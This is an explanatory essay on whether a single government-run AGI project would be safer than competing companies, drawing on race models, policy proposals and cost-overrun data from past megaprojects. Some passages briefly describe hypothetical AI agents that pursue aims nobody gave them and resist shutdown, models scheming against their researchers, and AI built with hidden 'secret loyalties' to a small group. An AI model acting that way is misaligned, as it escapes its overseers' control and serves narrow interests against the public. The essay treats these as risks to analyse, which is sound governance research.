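# What the record of large state projects predicts about a centralized AGI project

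## What a single AGI project would be, and who proposes one

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. Several companies, most of them American or Chinese, are competing to build it. Some officials, researchers and campaigners want one government, or a group of governments, to take over that work and run it as a single project. They most often compare such a project to the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War.

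A *central project* is a single AGI effort, run by one government or several jointly, that absorbs or replaces the leading private efforts. *Distributed development* is the present arrangement, in which several competing companies build frontier AI (the most capable current models) under varying degrees of regulation. Both arrangements produce *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, so both sides of the debate spend much of their effort on security.

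A central project would also be a *megaproject*, a large, complex venture that typically costs a billion dollars or more, takes years and involves many public and private parties. The Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield estimated in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) that the data centre for a frontier training run in 2030 could draw 5 gigawatts, as much as the largest nuclear power plants produce, after hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. On those figures the companies' own building programmes are megaprojects too, so a central project would differ from them mainly in who directs it rather than in size.

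### Degrees of state control

Regulation is the lightest form of state control. Companies own their models and decide what to build, under conditions set by the state. Belfield groups the usual conditions into four types: companies notify the government before a frontier training run, describe their security, report large data centres and share the results of safety tests. Over time, a regulator could also require companies to get its approval before training or releasing a model, but there would still be several developers.

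The next option is government contracts, under which the state pays companies to pursue AGI and can give their orders for chips or power priority, while the companies stay separate. In a merged public-private project, the leading laboratories pool their researchers and computers in one venture under government direction, though private owners may keep a share. Full nationalization goes furthest, with the state owning the companies and employing their staff.

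A central AGI project begins when competing developers merge. Nationalization does not guarantee a merger, since a state could take over two companies and leave their rivals alone. Government shareholdings are harder to classify. Tech Policy Press describes small, non-voting public stakes as one way for AI companies to win back public trust. A government with such a stake would have less control over a training run than a regulator with the power to forbid it. Yet the free-market R Street Institute, in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, counts equity stakes as "soft" nationalization and outright ownership as "hard" nationalization. The proposals support the warning in the Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* that the word "nationalization" can obscure as much as it clarifies.

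### The proposals

The most official proposal came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress. The first recommendation in the USCC's *2024 Report to Congress*, which all twelve commissioners approved, is "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commissioners defined AGI as systems that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is a higher bar than most definitions set. They recommended giving the executive branch authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and giving the goods those companies need a "DX rating", the highest priority for US defence orders.

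Commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios (2025) that America had to be the first mover, because China might at any time prove further ahead than anyone expected, and that the way to do so was through "contract vehicles with AI companies". Asked about the danger that people could lose control of AGI, Kuiken acknowledged risks along the way and said that the American government was a better holder of the capability than the Chinese one. He did not say whether anyone could control it. Despite its name, the programme would work through contracts, and Congress could fund it in full without ending competition among the companies.

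Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, went further in 2024 in *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He mainly forecasts that the American government will run an AGI effort in some form by 2027 or 2028, because he thinks no state will leave a decisive military technology to start-ups. He expects it will probably be a joint venture of cloud providers, AI laboratories and government, bound by defence contracts, after the laboratories have "voluntarily" merged. As of December 2026, the laboratories are still separate. The chapter also defends the idea on four grounds.

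Aschenbrenner's first argument is about security. He thinks a private company probably could not withstand the full force of Chinese espionage, because that would take help from the intelligence agencies, constant monitoring of staff and physical protection of data centres. Second, he argues that no chief executive should command what amounts to a weapon of mass destruction. Courts, constitutions and generals who refuse illegal orders have restrained governments for centuries, whereas the special governance structures of AI laboratories, he writes, "collapsed the first time they were tested". Third, competing companies are under pressure to race, while a single project with a clear lead could use some of it to solve safety problems. Lastly, a government could use the lead to impose a nonproliferation regime on rivals. Aschenbrenner admits he has no confidence that a government project would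 be competent, but he thinks the alternative is worse.

Other proposals would share control among countries. Some are called a "CERN for AI", after the European particle-physics laboratory that its member states fund jointly. In mild versions, governments pay for shared computers and open research while companies keep competing. In strong versions, the joint laboratory does the most dangerous work and companies stay out of it. Supporters cite pooled money, wider public access and less racing. The Multinational AGI Consortium, which Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed in 2023, is a strong version. It would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and its members would enforce a moratorium on everyone else. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis wanted to reduce the chance of an uncontrollable system while leaving narrow AI free to develop, and they set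 aside whether states would agree to the plan.

Belfield proposes a more gradual approach, in which the United States, its allies and the companies form a partnership. It would start with a pilot, expand if the pilot worked, and only later absorb the remaining projects. Belfield expects such a partnership to be more legitimate, more secure and less prone to misuse than a project under Big Tech or a single state. It would attract members by offering access to scarce advanced chips.

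The research group Forethought has published a draft treaty for a joint effort in *An international project to develop AGI*, and a separate argument about political power in *AGI and World Government* (2026). The second considers a scenario in which AI progresses so fast that whoever builds AGI first effectively governs the world. In that case, Forethought would want a coalition of democracies to build it, bound by an interim agreement with fixed, weighted votes. It argues that a company's system would by default obey its chief executive or largest shareholders, and that a single government could turn authoritarian with nobody inside the project to oppose it. Forethought describes these as weakly held conclusions from one scenario, which other considerations might outweigh.

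In 2026 the argument moved into ordinary politics and shifted from security to ownership. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the public take a 50% stake in companies such as OpenAI, with the proceeds going into a public wealth fund. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with the principle but not the percentage (Euronews, 2026). President Trump hinted that he also favoured government stakes (Ma, 2026). Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, warned fellow executives that "the momentum is on the side of people who want to nationalize" (Fortune, 2026). None of these proposals would merge the companies or put the state in charge of research.

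Two later calls ask for outright public ownership. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) propose that, if investors abandon the two companies, they become national laboratories, with their data centres run like water or electricity utilities. They expect this to bring more transparency, democratic oversight and fewer duplicate training runs. They also want the new agencies to give up on AGI, which they call a fanciful goal, so their plan would not create an AGI project. The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, would seize the companies without compensation under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. He argues that this is a matter of sovereignty, because a few rich owners control a weapon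 of mass destruction and a technology that threatens people's jobs.

The US government already has an AI programme, the Genesis Mission, that officials liken to the Manhattan Project, but the Chinese outlet Huxiu (2026) described the programme's purpose as speeding up scientific discovery.

### The case against

Defenders of the market object to nearly every form of state control. The R Street Institute makes four arguments. First, officials would pick winners, and the trial and error that produced today's models would dwindle. Second, companies would compete for political favour, and the officials overseeing them would come to protect them. The institute's example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which once set American air fares and routes. Its own chairman, the economist Alfred Kahn, worked to abolish it because he found that it so thoroughly served the airline industry. Third, America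 would lose the private dynamism that gives it an edge over China. Fourth, a government with a hand in AI companies could shape what their models tell people. The institute points out that the Trump administration used its special stake in U.S. Steel to keep an unprofitable Illinois plant open, and sees no reason why similar pressure could not influence a chatbot's answers.

The Cato Institute (2026) likewise fears that both the Sanders and the Trump plans would become means of state control. In Singapore, Vikram Khanna (2026) replied in *Who should own AI?* to two economists who favoured nationalizing parts of the industry, saying that the state would do better as referee than as main player. These objections differ in how they bear on safety. Political favouritism and pressure on speech are abuses of power. Slower innovation is a drawback for people who want growth but may be an advantage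 for those who fear an accident.

People whose main concern is catastrophe disagree about centralizing. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson found the overall balance very unclear, but tentatively guessed that centralizing would be bad because it would concentrate power. Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects uncontrolled AI to end in human extinction. Their *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) compares an American national project with a "light-touch" world much like today's. They reject both in favor of an international halt, and rate the risk of losing control as high in each. Under the national project, they lower the risk of misuse from high to low because fewer people would have access, but raise the risks of war and of a bad regime becoming entrenched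 from medium to high. These ratings are the researchers' judgement, not measurements, but they show why it is hard to give a single verdict on whether centralizing is safer when it could reduce some risks and increase others.

Other critics would let companies keep developing AGI but change the terms on which they compete. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a plan to delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until 2040, publish all research and let dozens of companies reach the frontier. Nick Bostrom's open investment model would leave AGI with a company in which people all over the world could buy shares. Researchers at the think tank RAND, whose paper Clark (2026) summarized in *Import AI 473*, advise the United States not to commit to a path yet and to spend money on keeping its options open.

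### Five outcomes, and why old projects bear on them

Most of these arguments come down to a handful of things that could go well or badly:

- Loss of control or severe accident. A laboratory sets AI agents to automate its research, the agents pursue aims that nobody gave them, and the staff cannot shut them down.
- Theft of model weights. A foreign intelligence service copies a finished model. Belfield, using RAND's five-level scale of security, wrote in 2024 that no AI company had reached the third level, at which it could probably keep out criminal gangs and disloyal insiders.
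- Misuse by outsiders. A customer uses a released model to help make a biological weapon.
- Abuse of power by those in charge. A chief executive whose AGI takes orders from the chief executive alone stops listening to the board, a case that Forethought considers, or a president does the same to a legislature.
- The ability to slow down or stop. Aschenbrenner imagines managers who see warning signs in their safety tests and want to delay the next training run by three months, just as intelligence arrives that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. Somebody must be able to order the delay and make it stick.

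War between great powers, which Barnett and Scher count separately, enters here only through its effects on these five.

Nobody has built AGI under government control, so a direct comparison is impossible. When a plan is new, forecasters of large projects use a reference class, a set of similar, finished projects whose results help them predict the next one. A central AGI project would be organized like many past government projects, with a deadline set by a rival, classified work, large contractors and overseers with a stake in its success. Advocates appeal to the same precedents. Kuiken cited both Apollo and the Manhattan Project as proof that contracts with industry can reach a great technical goal. Treating those projects' successes as evidence means their leaks and accidents must count too.

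In *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026), Rebecca Gibbons cites two experts who point out that nuclear weapons have no equivalent of releasing a powerful, general and improvable tool to the public. Past weapons programmes are therefore little guide to misuse by customers. Gibbons does find the comparison with nuclear weapons useful on one point, which is the danger of giving enormous responsibility to single individuals, whether presidents or chief executives.

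The evidence starts with theoretical models of how one developer or several would behave. Databases of finished projects come next. They record delays and cost overruns (actual cost minus the estimate at approval, as a percentage of that estimate, in constant prices), and they show whether the results have a fat tail, meaning that extreme cases are common enough to make the average a poor guide. Studies of public and private operators doing the same work follow, then histories of secret weapons programmes, which relied on compartmentalization, or limiting each worker's knowledge to what their own task requires. Accident inquiries deal with safety culture, the shared habits that decide whether people report hazards and whether managers act on the reports. Audits of programmes that oversaw themselves give evidence on capture, in which an overseer serves the body it is meant to oversee. The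 last two kinds of evidence are the record of multinational science projects and the conduct of AI companies and government AI programmes up to late 2026.

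## Models and arguments about one developer or several

The main safety argument for a single project is that competitors cut corners on safety to win. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turned this idea into a simple mathematical model, and much of the later theory builds on that model.

### A race in which precautions cost speed

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's skill is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). A team's score is its skill minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score finishes first, and its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

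A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the *enmity* between teams. At e = 0 a team does not care which team wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum skill level, μ, determines how much skill matters. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score, which is decisive if skills differ by a fraction of a point and nearly useless if they differ by ten.

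Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can gain by changing only its own choice. Suppose no team knows any team's skill, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning, rather than losing to an equally careful rival, is worth s − s(1 − e), or se, so the team gains εse/μ. But the team would have won anyway one time in n, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε, so it loses ε/n on average. The gain and loss balance when s = μ/(en). The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en), which falls to zero once μ reaches en.

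If each team knows its own skill, x, but not the other teams', it chooses a safety level of x/k, capped at 1, where k = en − e + 1. Less skilled teams therefore take more risk. The chance of disaster is 1 − nμ/((n + 1)k) when μ is below k, and kⁿ/((n + 1)μⁿ) otherwise.

If every team knows the others' skill, only the gap Δ between the best team and the runner-up matters. To draw level with a leader whose safety level is s, the runner-up must cut its own to s − Δ. Winning at that level is worth s − Δ to the runner-up, and letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). These are equal when s = Δ/e. The leader chooses that level, because a higher one would give the runner-up a reason to overtake. If Δ exceeds e, the leader chooses the maximum level, 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) when μ is below e. When μ is higher, the chance is that expression plus (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ).

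For example, two teams might have the highest enmity, e = 1, and a maximum skill of μ = 2. Because μ equals en, both teams take full precautions when they have no information, and the risk is zero. If each knows only its own skill, k is 2 and the risk is 2²/(3 × 2²), or 33%. If both know both skills, the risk is 1 − 2/3 + 1/12, or 42%. The same formulas give the other rows below, all for μ = 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk if nobody knows any team's skill | Risk if each team knows its own | Risk if all know everyone's |
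|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0% | 25% | 32% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 1 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Enmity between teams raises the risk, and adding teams usually does too. But adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own skill and skill matters a great deal. With the importance of skill set at μ = 5 and enmity at e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom beats four others. Teams that know nothing about anyone's skill, including their own, are always at least as safe as teams that know more. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging groups to merge and building trust between them. They are more cautious about secrecy, which can lower the risk in the model but makes real agreements harder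 to reach.

A merger can increase the risk if it also raises enmity. Suppose two national projects replace three companies that had an enmity of 0.5, and each project would regard the other's victory as a disaster. The risk rises from 25% to 33% if teams know their own skill, and from 32% to 42% if they know each other's. Most proposals for a central project would leave at least one rival abroad, so this case fits them better than a race with a single entrant.

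The case for a monopoly depends heavily on the assumption that safety's only drawback is slower development. In the model, any team can choose complete safety, so a team without rivals would choose it and the risk would disappear. The model doesn't account for a lone developer that misjudges a danger, ignores its engineers or works to a politician's deadline.

Who suffers from a disaster also matters. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that Armstrong and colleagues give every firm a payoff of zero after a disaster, so all firms suffer equally. In *To regulate or not* (2019), which models repeated rounds of development, only developers who skip precautions risk a setback, so each developer has a selfish reason to be careful. Confining the risk to careless developers is realistic for a failed product but much less so for an AI that escapes everyone's control.

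### Slowing the race without a merger

Li Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models how fast rival laboratories would advance AI and why. In the model, each laboratory chooses what share of its computing power to devote to making AI more capable. A catastrophe at any of them ruins them all, and a laboratory that arrives early has better odds of winning a commercial prize.

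Competing laboratories hurry for two reasons. Each bears only part of the danger its speed creates, and each can take the prize from the others by arriving first. With N laboratories, each will accept another month of delay only if that month cuts the accumulated hazard by at least Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much an early arrival improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. If one rule sets the same pace for all of them, one laboratory still wins the prize, and the industry as a whole gains from any month of delay that cuts the hazard by more than r. In Gan's three-laboratory example, the thresholds are 8.3% a month for racing laboratories and 0.25% a month under the common rule.

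The three racing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. With two laboratories, this takes about 28 months and the risk is 53%, while with four or five it takes under 15 months and the risk is 81%. Under the common rule, it takes 69 months and the risk is 6%. These figures describe a scenario. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and fitted the rest of the model around them. If the starting risk is 25% instead of 75%, the common rule lowers it to about 4%.

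Gan's common rule leaves the laboratories separate. If racing is the problem, a binding limit on speed could solve it, and a central project is only one way to impose that limit. A voluntary promise would do much less. If only one of the three laboratories slows to the coordinated pace, the reduction in risk is 27% of what the rule would achieve.

The model leaves out foreign competitors, but one of its variations gives a rough idea of their effect. If the common rule can delay arrival by at most 12 months, perhaps because a rival country is a year behind, the risk falls only from 75% to 47%. All these gains depend on safety research making progress during the delay. Gan finds that without such progress, slowing down only adds months of exposure to dangerous systems, and racing laboratories would not do it, nor would a common rule require it.

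### Forethought's case against a single project

Hadshar and Davidson's note for Forethought, first published in December 2024 and updated in March 2025, is broader than the race models but has no equations. The single project it considers would be Western, so China would remain a rival.

They expect a single project to reduce racing between Western developers, though perhaps not by much, because teams inside it could still compete and regulation could restrain separate companies. Competition also has benefits that the race models leave out. Companies have reason to look for faults in each other's systems, to publish safety research to appear responsible, and to sell safer products if customers can tell the difference.

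Centralizing American AGI development could either ease or intensify the race with China. Pooling America's computers might lengthen its lead, and a country with a long lead can slow down later without falling behind. But China might respond by centralizing too, or by blockading Taiwan, and bureaucracy could cancel out the American gain. A project that its founders justified as a way to beat China might also be politically hard to pause, however far ahead it was.

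Forethought is more confident that a single project would concentrate power. Rival developers have the technical skill and the motive to expose malpractice. Without rivals, somebody could more easily build *secret loyalties* into an AI, meaning hidden biases toward a small group's interests. Competition also pushes companies to sell their best models, whereas a monopoly could sell old ones and keep the new ones for itself. Finally, a president could supervise one project more closely than five. The worst outcome Hadshar and Davidson fear is a coup and a permanent dictatorship.

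Designers could give the project an independent board, or require it to share its models with companies that compete to sell them. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that such limits would last, because they would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", and a project with enormous power could ignore them. But competition reliably limits a company's power only while its rivals have similar capabilities. If one company's AI begins to improve itself and the company pulls far ahead, power concentrates even without a merger. To prevent this, Forethought suggests outside oversight of the leader, cheap public access to models almost as good as its best, and a duty to sell somewhat weaker models outright to its rivals.

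They say their tentative verdict against centralizing could be wrong if separate companies prove impossible to secure or regulate, if China cannot speed up, or if somebody designs a single project with robust limits on its power. The verdict also depends on their estimate that the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI whose goals differ from those its makers intended) is below 10%. A reader who replied to the note observed that concentrated power is only a danger if people keep control of the AI. Anyone who thinks people will probably lose control should care less about the number of projects than about the quality of whichever one builds AGI first.

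### One bad system or one good one

The objection that Forethought took most seriously compares each new AGI to a ball drawn from an urn in which some balls are misaligned. More projects mean more draws, even if nobody is racing. If each draw carries a 5% risk, the chance of at least one misaligned AGI is 5% with one project, 14% with three and 23% with five. The reader who raised the objection argued that destroying humanity is easier than protecting it, so a good AGI that arrived three months earlier might not save anyone from a bad one. On this view, it would be better to draw once, inspect the result carefully and use it to make the next draw safer.

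The percentages for several projects depend on the assumption that projects fail independently. Companies that train models by similar methods may all fail or all succeed together, in which case extra projects would add much less risk. A single project would also face the risk of failure again with each new model it trained.

Forethought replied that one good project might protect the others. It could find a way to align AI and share it, or produce convincing evidence that ordinary training leads to systems that seek power, which regulators and competitors would have to respond to. Five projects, two of which have solved alignment, might therefore be safer than a single project with a two-in-five chance of solving it. The critic answered that companies had shown little willingness to share valuable secrets with competitors.

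Both sides made some concessions. The critic became more optimistic about what strong evidence could achieve. In a later exchange, one of Forethought's authors was more worried about racing than before, and thought two projects were probably better than either one or six. Most of the benefit of having several developers may therefore come from adding the second, and little from adding a sixth. The two sides still disagree mostly about whether well-behaved AI could defend people against badly behaved AI, which the record of past state projects can't settle.

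### Theft and proliferation

Merging the developers into one project would leave fewer security systems for spies to break into, and the government could give that project its best protection. But the project would also be a more tempting target. China would see a national effort as a sign that Washington considered AGI decisive, and Chinese spies might attack sooner, before the defences were ready. The project might also employ more people than all the laboratories it replaced, which would give spies more people to approach. Hadshar and Davidson gave the example of three laboratories with 100 employees each becoming one project with 1,000.

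One reader answered with invented numbers. Suppose a thief has a 50% chance of success against a central project. Against three companies, the thief must divide the effort, so the chance against each falls to 33%, but the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.67³, or 70%. This assumes that the three attempts are independent and that any company's model is as valuable as the central project's. Forethought replied that the aim is to be secure enough. It expected that the American government could bring between two and five projects to the fourth level of RAND's five-level security scale, and possibly to the fifth. That would be a big change from 2024, when Belfield rated no company as high as the third level.

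Another reader objected to comparing a centralized project with several developers on the same date. The centralized project, being better funded, might be ahead by then and so a more attractive target for theft. At equal capability, the reader argued, the incentive to steal would be the same and the centralized project would have stronger security. Forethought still thought that the government's decision to centralize would itself push China to try harder to steal from the project.

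These arguments support government control more strongly as a way to slow proliferation, the spread of dangerous AI to many hands, than as a way to prevent theft by China. China has more skill and motive than almost any other thief, so it might still get through stronger defences that would stop criminals and smaller states. A government project could also decline to sell models that help people build weapons. One reader pointed out that nobody wants a competitive market in other weapons of mass destruction.

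But restricting access is also how a monopoly gains power over everyone else. One compromise in the replies would give a single project only the initial, most expensive stage of training and basic safety tests. More than five companies would then adapt and sell its models. This would end the Western race at the stage where new capabilities appear, and keep the project itself out of commerce and politics. Its supporter admitted that nobody had shown the limits would hold. Any such restraint on the race may also weaken over time. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that better algorithms will probably let others build very powerful AI on ordinary hardware in the long run.

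### Racing another country

Forethought mostly compares one Western project with several. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, ask whether a state should race to superintelligence at all. For the sake of argument, they accept race advocates' beliefs that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers, and that states understand this and act rationally to survive. They argue that both beliefs make racing reckless.

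If superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, that power would have reason to attack the project before it finished, with cyberweapons, conventional missiles or even a limited nuclear strike. A racing state can avoid this threat only if its rivals do not grasp what is at stake, if it can hide an enormous project, or if its rivals think they can win the race. If they think they can win, the race is close and the state may lose. If the state finished first, it would own a system that, by assumption, could defeat a superpower's armed forces, so losing control of that system would threaten the state's own existence. Whoever directed the system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens, who would have had no say in the hurried, secret programme that built it.

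Katzke and Futerman call the contest a *trust dilemma*, in which both sides like mutual restraint best and each races only if it expects the other to. This differs from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. The remedy is an agreement that each side can check. They think that would work because a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and would not be integrated into the economy. That seems doubtful while the most advanced models are also commercial products. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, also use a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

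The argument holds only if AI brings a sudden leap in military power. If AI improves gradually and states benefit by spreading it through their economies, as Katzke and Futerman think possible for AGI, rivals can keep up and have less reason to attack. The argument also applies to any race between states, whether a ministry or several companies do the work. It counts most against a project whose declared purpose is to win the race, such as the one the USCC recommended, and hardly at all against a joint project that includes China.

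Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, divide the dangers of an AI race into losing the race, starting a war and losing control of the AI. They are less sure than Katzke and Futerman that a rival would attack, because policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, a strike might not stop the work, and both leading countries have nuclear weapons. But they think an attack would be more likely if one side could see the other's AI rapidly improving itself. A declared national project would make policymakers less likely to dismiss superintelligence, since it would show that a government took the idea seriously.

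They also respond to Aschenbrenner's claim that America could use part of a lead to work on safety. The plan assumes that China would not attack first, that America could then impose its terms on China without unacceptable losses, and that an American government would make safety a priority. They see little sign that the Trump administration makes safety a priority. They also doubt that China is racing to build superintelligence, and warn that American talk of a race could cause one.

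Rendall and colleagues make one point in favour of central control, provided that it is wide enough. When many people can each take a dangerous step and disagree about the danger, the least cautious of them decides for everybody, a problem known as the *unilateralist's curse*. They cite a 2020 survey that counted 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Merging the American leaders would remove only a few of these programmes. A world monopoly would remove the rest, but it would face the obstacles that defeated plans for international control of atomic energy. They prefer shared safety research, because no country wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence and a good method could spread without a merger.

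### What theory leaves to evidence

People who agree on the logic still disagree about how a single project would behave, and there the historical record can help.

It is unclear whether a single project would reach AGI sooner than several competing ones. Pooling computers might speed up the work, but several of Forethought's readers expected centralization to slow it down, because a large organization makes thousands of small decisions about hiring, data and priorities, and a single project is unlikely to be managed as well as the best of several. One reader argued that nuclear fusion research slowed greatly after funding went to a few large reactors of one design. Another replied that fusion was hard and had to wait for better magnets and computers. The Manhattan Project does not settle the question, since hardly anyone in the West had been working on a bomb before it. A delay could improve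 safety if researchers used the time well, though Hadshar and Davidson would rather have competent managers who prioritize safety than a bureaucracy that slows everything equally.

The record of state projects can also help assess security. The estimates of a thief's chances of success were guesses, but secret weapons programmes are real cases of governments guarding a technology that a rival badly wanted.

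With one project, fewer people have to agree to a pause, and researchers who notice a model scheming against them could investigate without falling behind a domestic competitor. A government that closely supervised several companies could also order them all to stop, although one reader thought this would be harder if the best engineers stayed in the companies instead of joining the regulator. Neither arrangement helps if whoever has the authority to order a pause does not want one. A single project could still face a president's deadline and a foreign rival, and accident inquiries have found managers under that kind of pressure going ahead despite their engineers' warnings.

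## Databases of cost overruns and delays

Nobody knows whether one state project would reach AGI sooner than several companies, but records of finished projects show how far large projects usually run over budget and behind schedule. Of the five safety outcomes, these records are mainly relevant to the ability to slow down or stop, and less directly to accidents, since managers who have fallen behind may skip tests. They contain nothing on theft, misuse or abuse of power.

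Most of the data come from Bent Flyvbjerg, a professor emeritus at Oxford, and his collaborators. Their datasets overlap, and outsiders cannot verify all of them because project owners often share figures only under non-disclosure agreements. A team at Boston University and two cost analysts who work mostly with NASA data have collected their own figures, which serve as a partial check.

### Which estimate to start from

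Planners revise their estimates many times, so the size of a cost overrun depends on which estimate the researcher picks as the baseline. Suppose a railway's promoters first estimate $100 million, parliament approves $150 million, the builders sign contracts for $180 million and the final bill is $200 million. The overrun is 100% measured against the first estimate, 33% against the approved budget and 11% against the contracts.

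*Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* (Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues, 2018) measures overrun against the budget at the decision to build, in order to assess whether the people who approved a project had good information. Someone judging the builders would measure it against the contracts. For a centralized AGI project, the approved budget is the more useful baseline, since a legislature would rely on it when voting.

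### The main datasets

*Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou, 2026) makes the widest comparison. It covers 11,011 government and business projects of 23 types in 126 countries, worth $4.97 trillion in 2025 prices. Ten of the types appear below, with overruns measured from the final decision to invest.

| Project type | Projects | Mean overrun | Share more than 50% over |
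|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 41 | 1% | 2% |
| Roads | 2,086 | 15% | 10% |
| Rail | 372 | 39% | 27% |
| Defence | 115 | 52% | 20% |
| Buildings | 186 | 58% | 28% |
| Aerospace | 97 | 60% | 42% |
| IT | 5,360 | 73% | 18% |
| Nuclear power | 196 | 120% | 55% |
| Olympic Games | 21 | 157% | 76% |
| Nuclear waste storage | 25 | 233% | 52% |

Flyvbjerg and colleagues attribute the ranking to modularity. A solar farm repeats one small unit thousands of times, so a problem in one unit doesn't spread to the others. Engineers design most nuclear plants for a particular site, and an unexpected problem in one part can disrupt the rest. The true figures may be worse, because the researchers used only projects with reliable written records, and organizations that keep good records probably manage their projects better too.

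At Boston University, Benjamin Sovacool, Hanee Ryu and colleagues studied 662 energy projects in 83 countries and found a similar ranking, as Laura Hurley reports for the university. The average project cost 40% more than planned and took almost two years longer. Nuclear plants overran by 102.5% on average, or $1.56 billion each, while solar farms and transmission lines did best, often finishing early or under budget. The risk of overruns rose sharply for projects above 1,561 megawatts. A single power plant supplying the 5-gigawatt data centre Belfield described would be more than three times that size.

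How often projects overrun depends on which ones the researchers count. Flyvbjerg's group found overruns in 86% of large transport projects, with a mean of 28%. *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (Flyvbjerg, 2014) puts the share at nine in ten for megaprojects. A later count of his, reported in strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?*, covers 11,011 projects worth about $450 million each on average. Of these, 91.5% went over budget, over schedule or both, but only about half exceeded their budgets.

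*The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) covers 5,392 IT projects that finished between 2002 and 2014, with both estimated and actual costs for 4,677 of them. The median project cost what its planners expected, and underruns were about as common as overruns. But the mean cost was 1.8 times the estimate, because a few projects had very large overruns. The worst was a workflow software project that was budgeted at $1,500 and cost $425,000. The median estimate in the sample was $700,000, far less than the cost of a frontier training run.

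*Overspend?* (Budzier and Flyvbjerg, 2012) examined 1,355 public-sector IT projects with an average budget of $130 million. The typical project met its budget and took 24% longer than planned. But 18% of the projects went more than 25% over budget, and the typical project in that group cost 130% more and took 41% longer than planned.

Most space missions cost more than first estimated. Prince and Smart, in *Being Certain About Uncertainty*, analysed 132 cost histories, most of them from NASA, and found mean cost growth of 56.2% and a median of 35.1%. Results ranged from 26.8% under the estimate to 498.3% over. Eighteen projects at least doubled in cost, while seventeen met or beat their estimates. They measured growth from the systems requirements review, an early stage at which engineers settle what a spacecraft must do, so their figures are not directly comparable with overruns counted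 from approval. For example, the costs of thirteen recent missions grew by 23.9% on average from that review, but ended 2.7% below the budgets to which NASA later formally committed itself.

### Fat tails

IT projects have a higher mean overrun than aerospace projects, although the share that run more than 50% over is less than half as large. A few extreme overruns raise the IT average. Statisticians often describe such results with a Pareto distribution above some threshold, t. Of the cases above t, the share that exceed a larger value, x, is (t/x)^α, where a higher tail parameter, α, means that extreme results are rarer. If α is 1, one in ten of these cases exceeds ten times the threshold, and if α is 2, one in a hundred does.

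The parameter α also determines whether the tail has a finite average. When α is above 1, the average of the cases above the threshold t is αt/(α − 1), which is 2t when α is 2 and about 4.3t when α is 1.3. This average grows without limit as α approaches 1, and it is infinite when α is 1 or below. The variance, the usual measure of spread, is infinite when α is 2 or below.

For the IT projects that cost more than twice their estimates, the 2022 study found an α of 1.3. (Flyvbjerg and colleagues report it as 2.3 because their version of the formula has an exponent one higher.) At that α, about one in twenty of these projects costs more than twenty times its estimate. The most extreme cases were even more common than the formula predicts. *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2025) compared all 23 types and found that only IT had an α of 1 or less. *Regression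 to the Tail* (2020) gives an α between 1.2 and 1.7 for the Olympic Games, which overrun more often and by more on average. An α in that range implies a finite average and an infinite variance.

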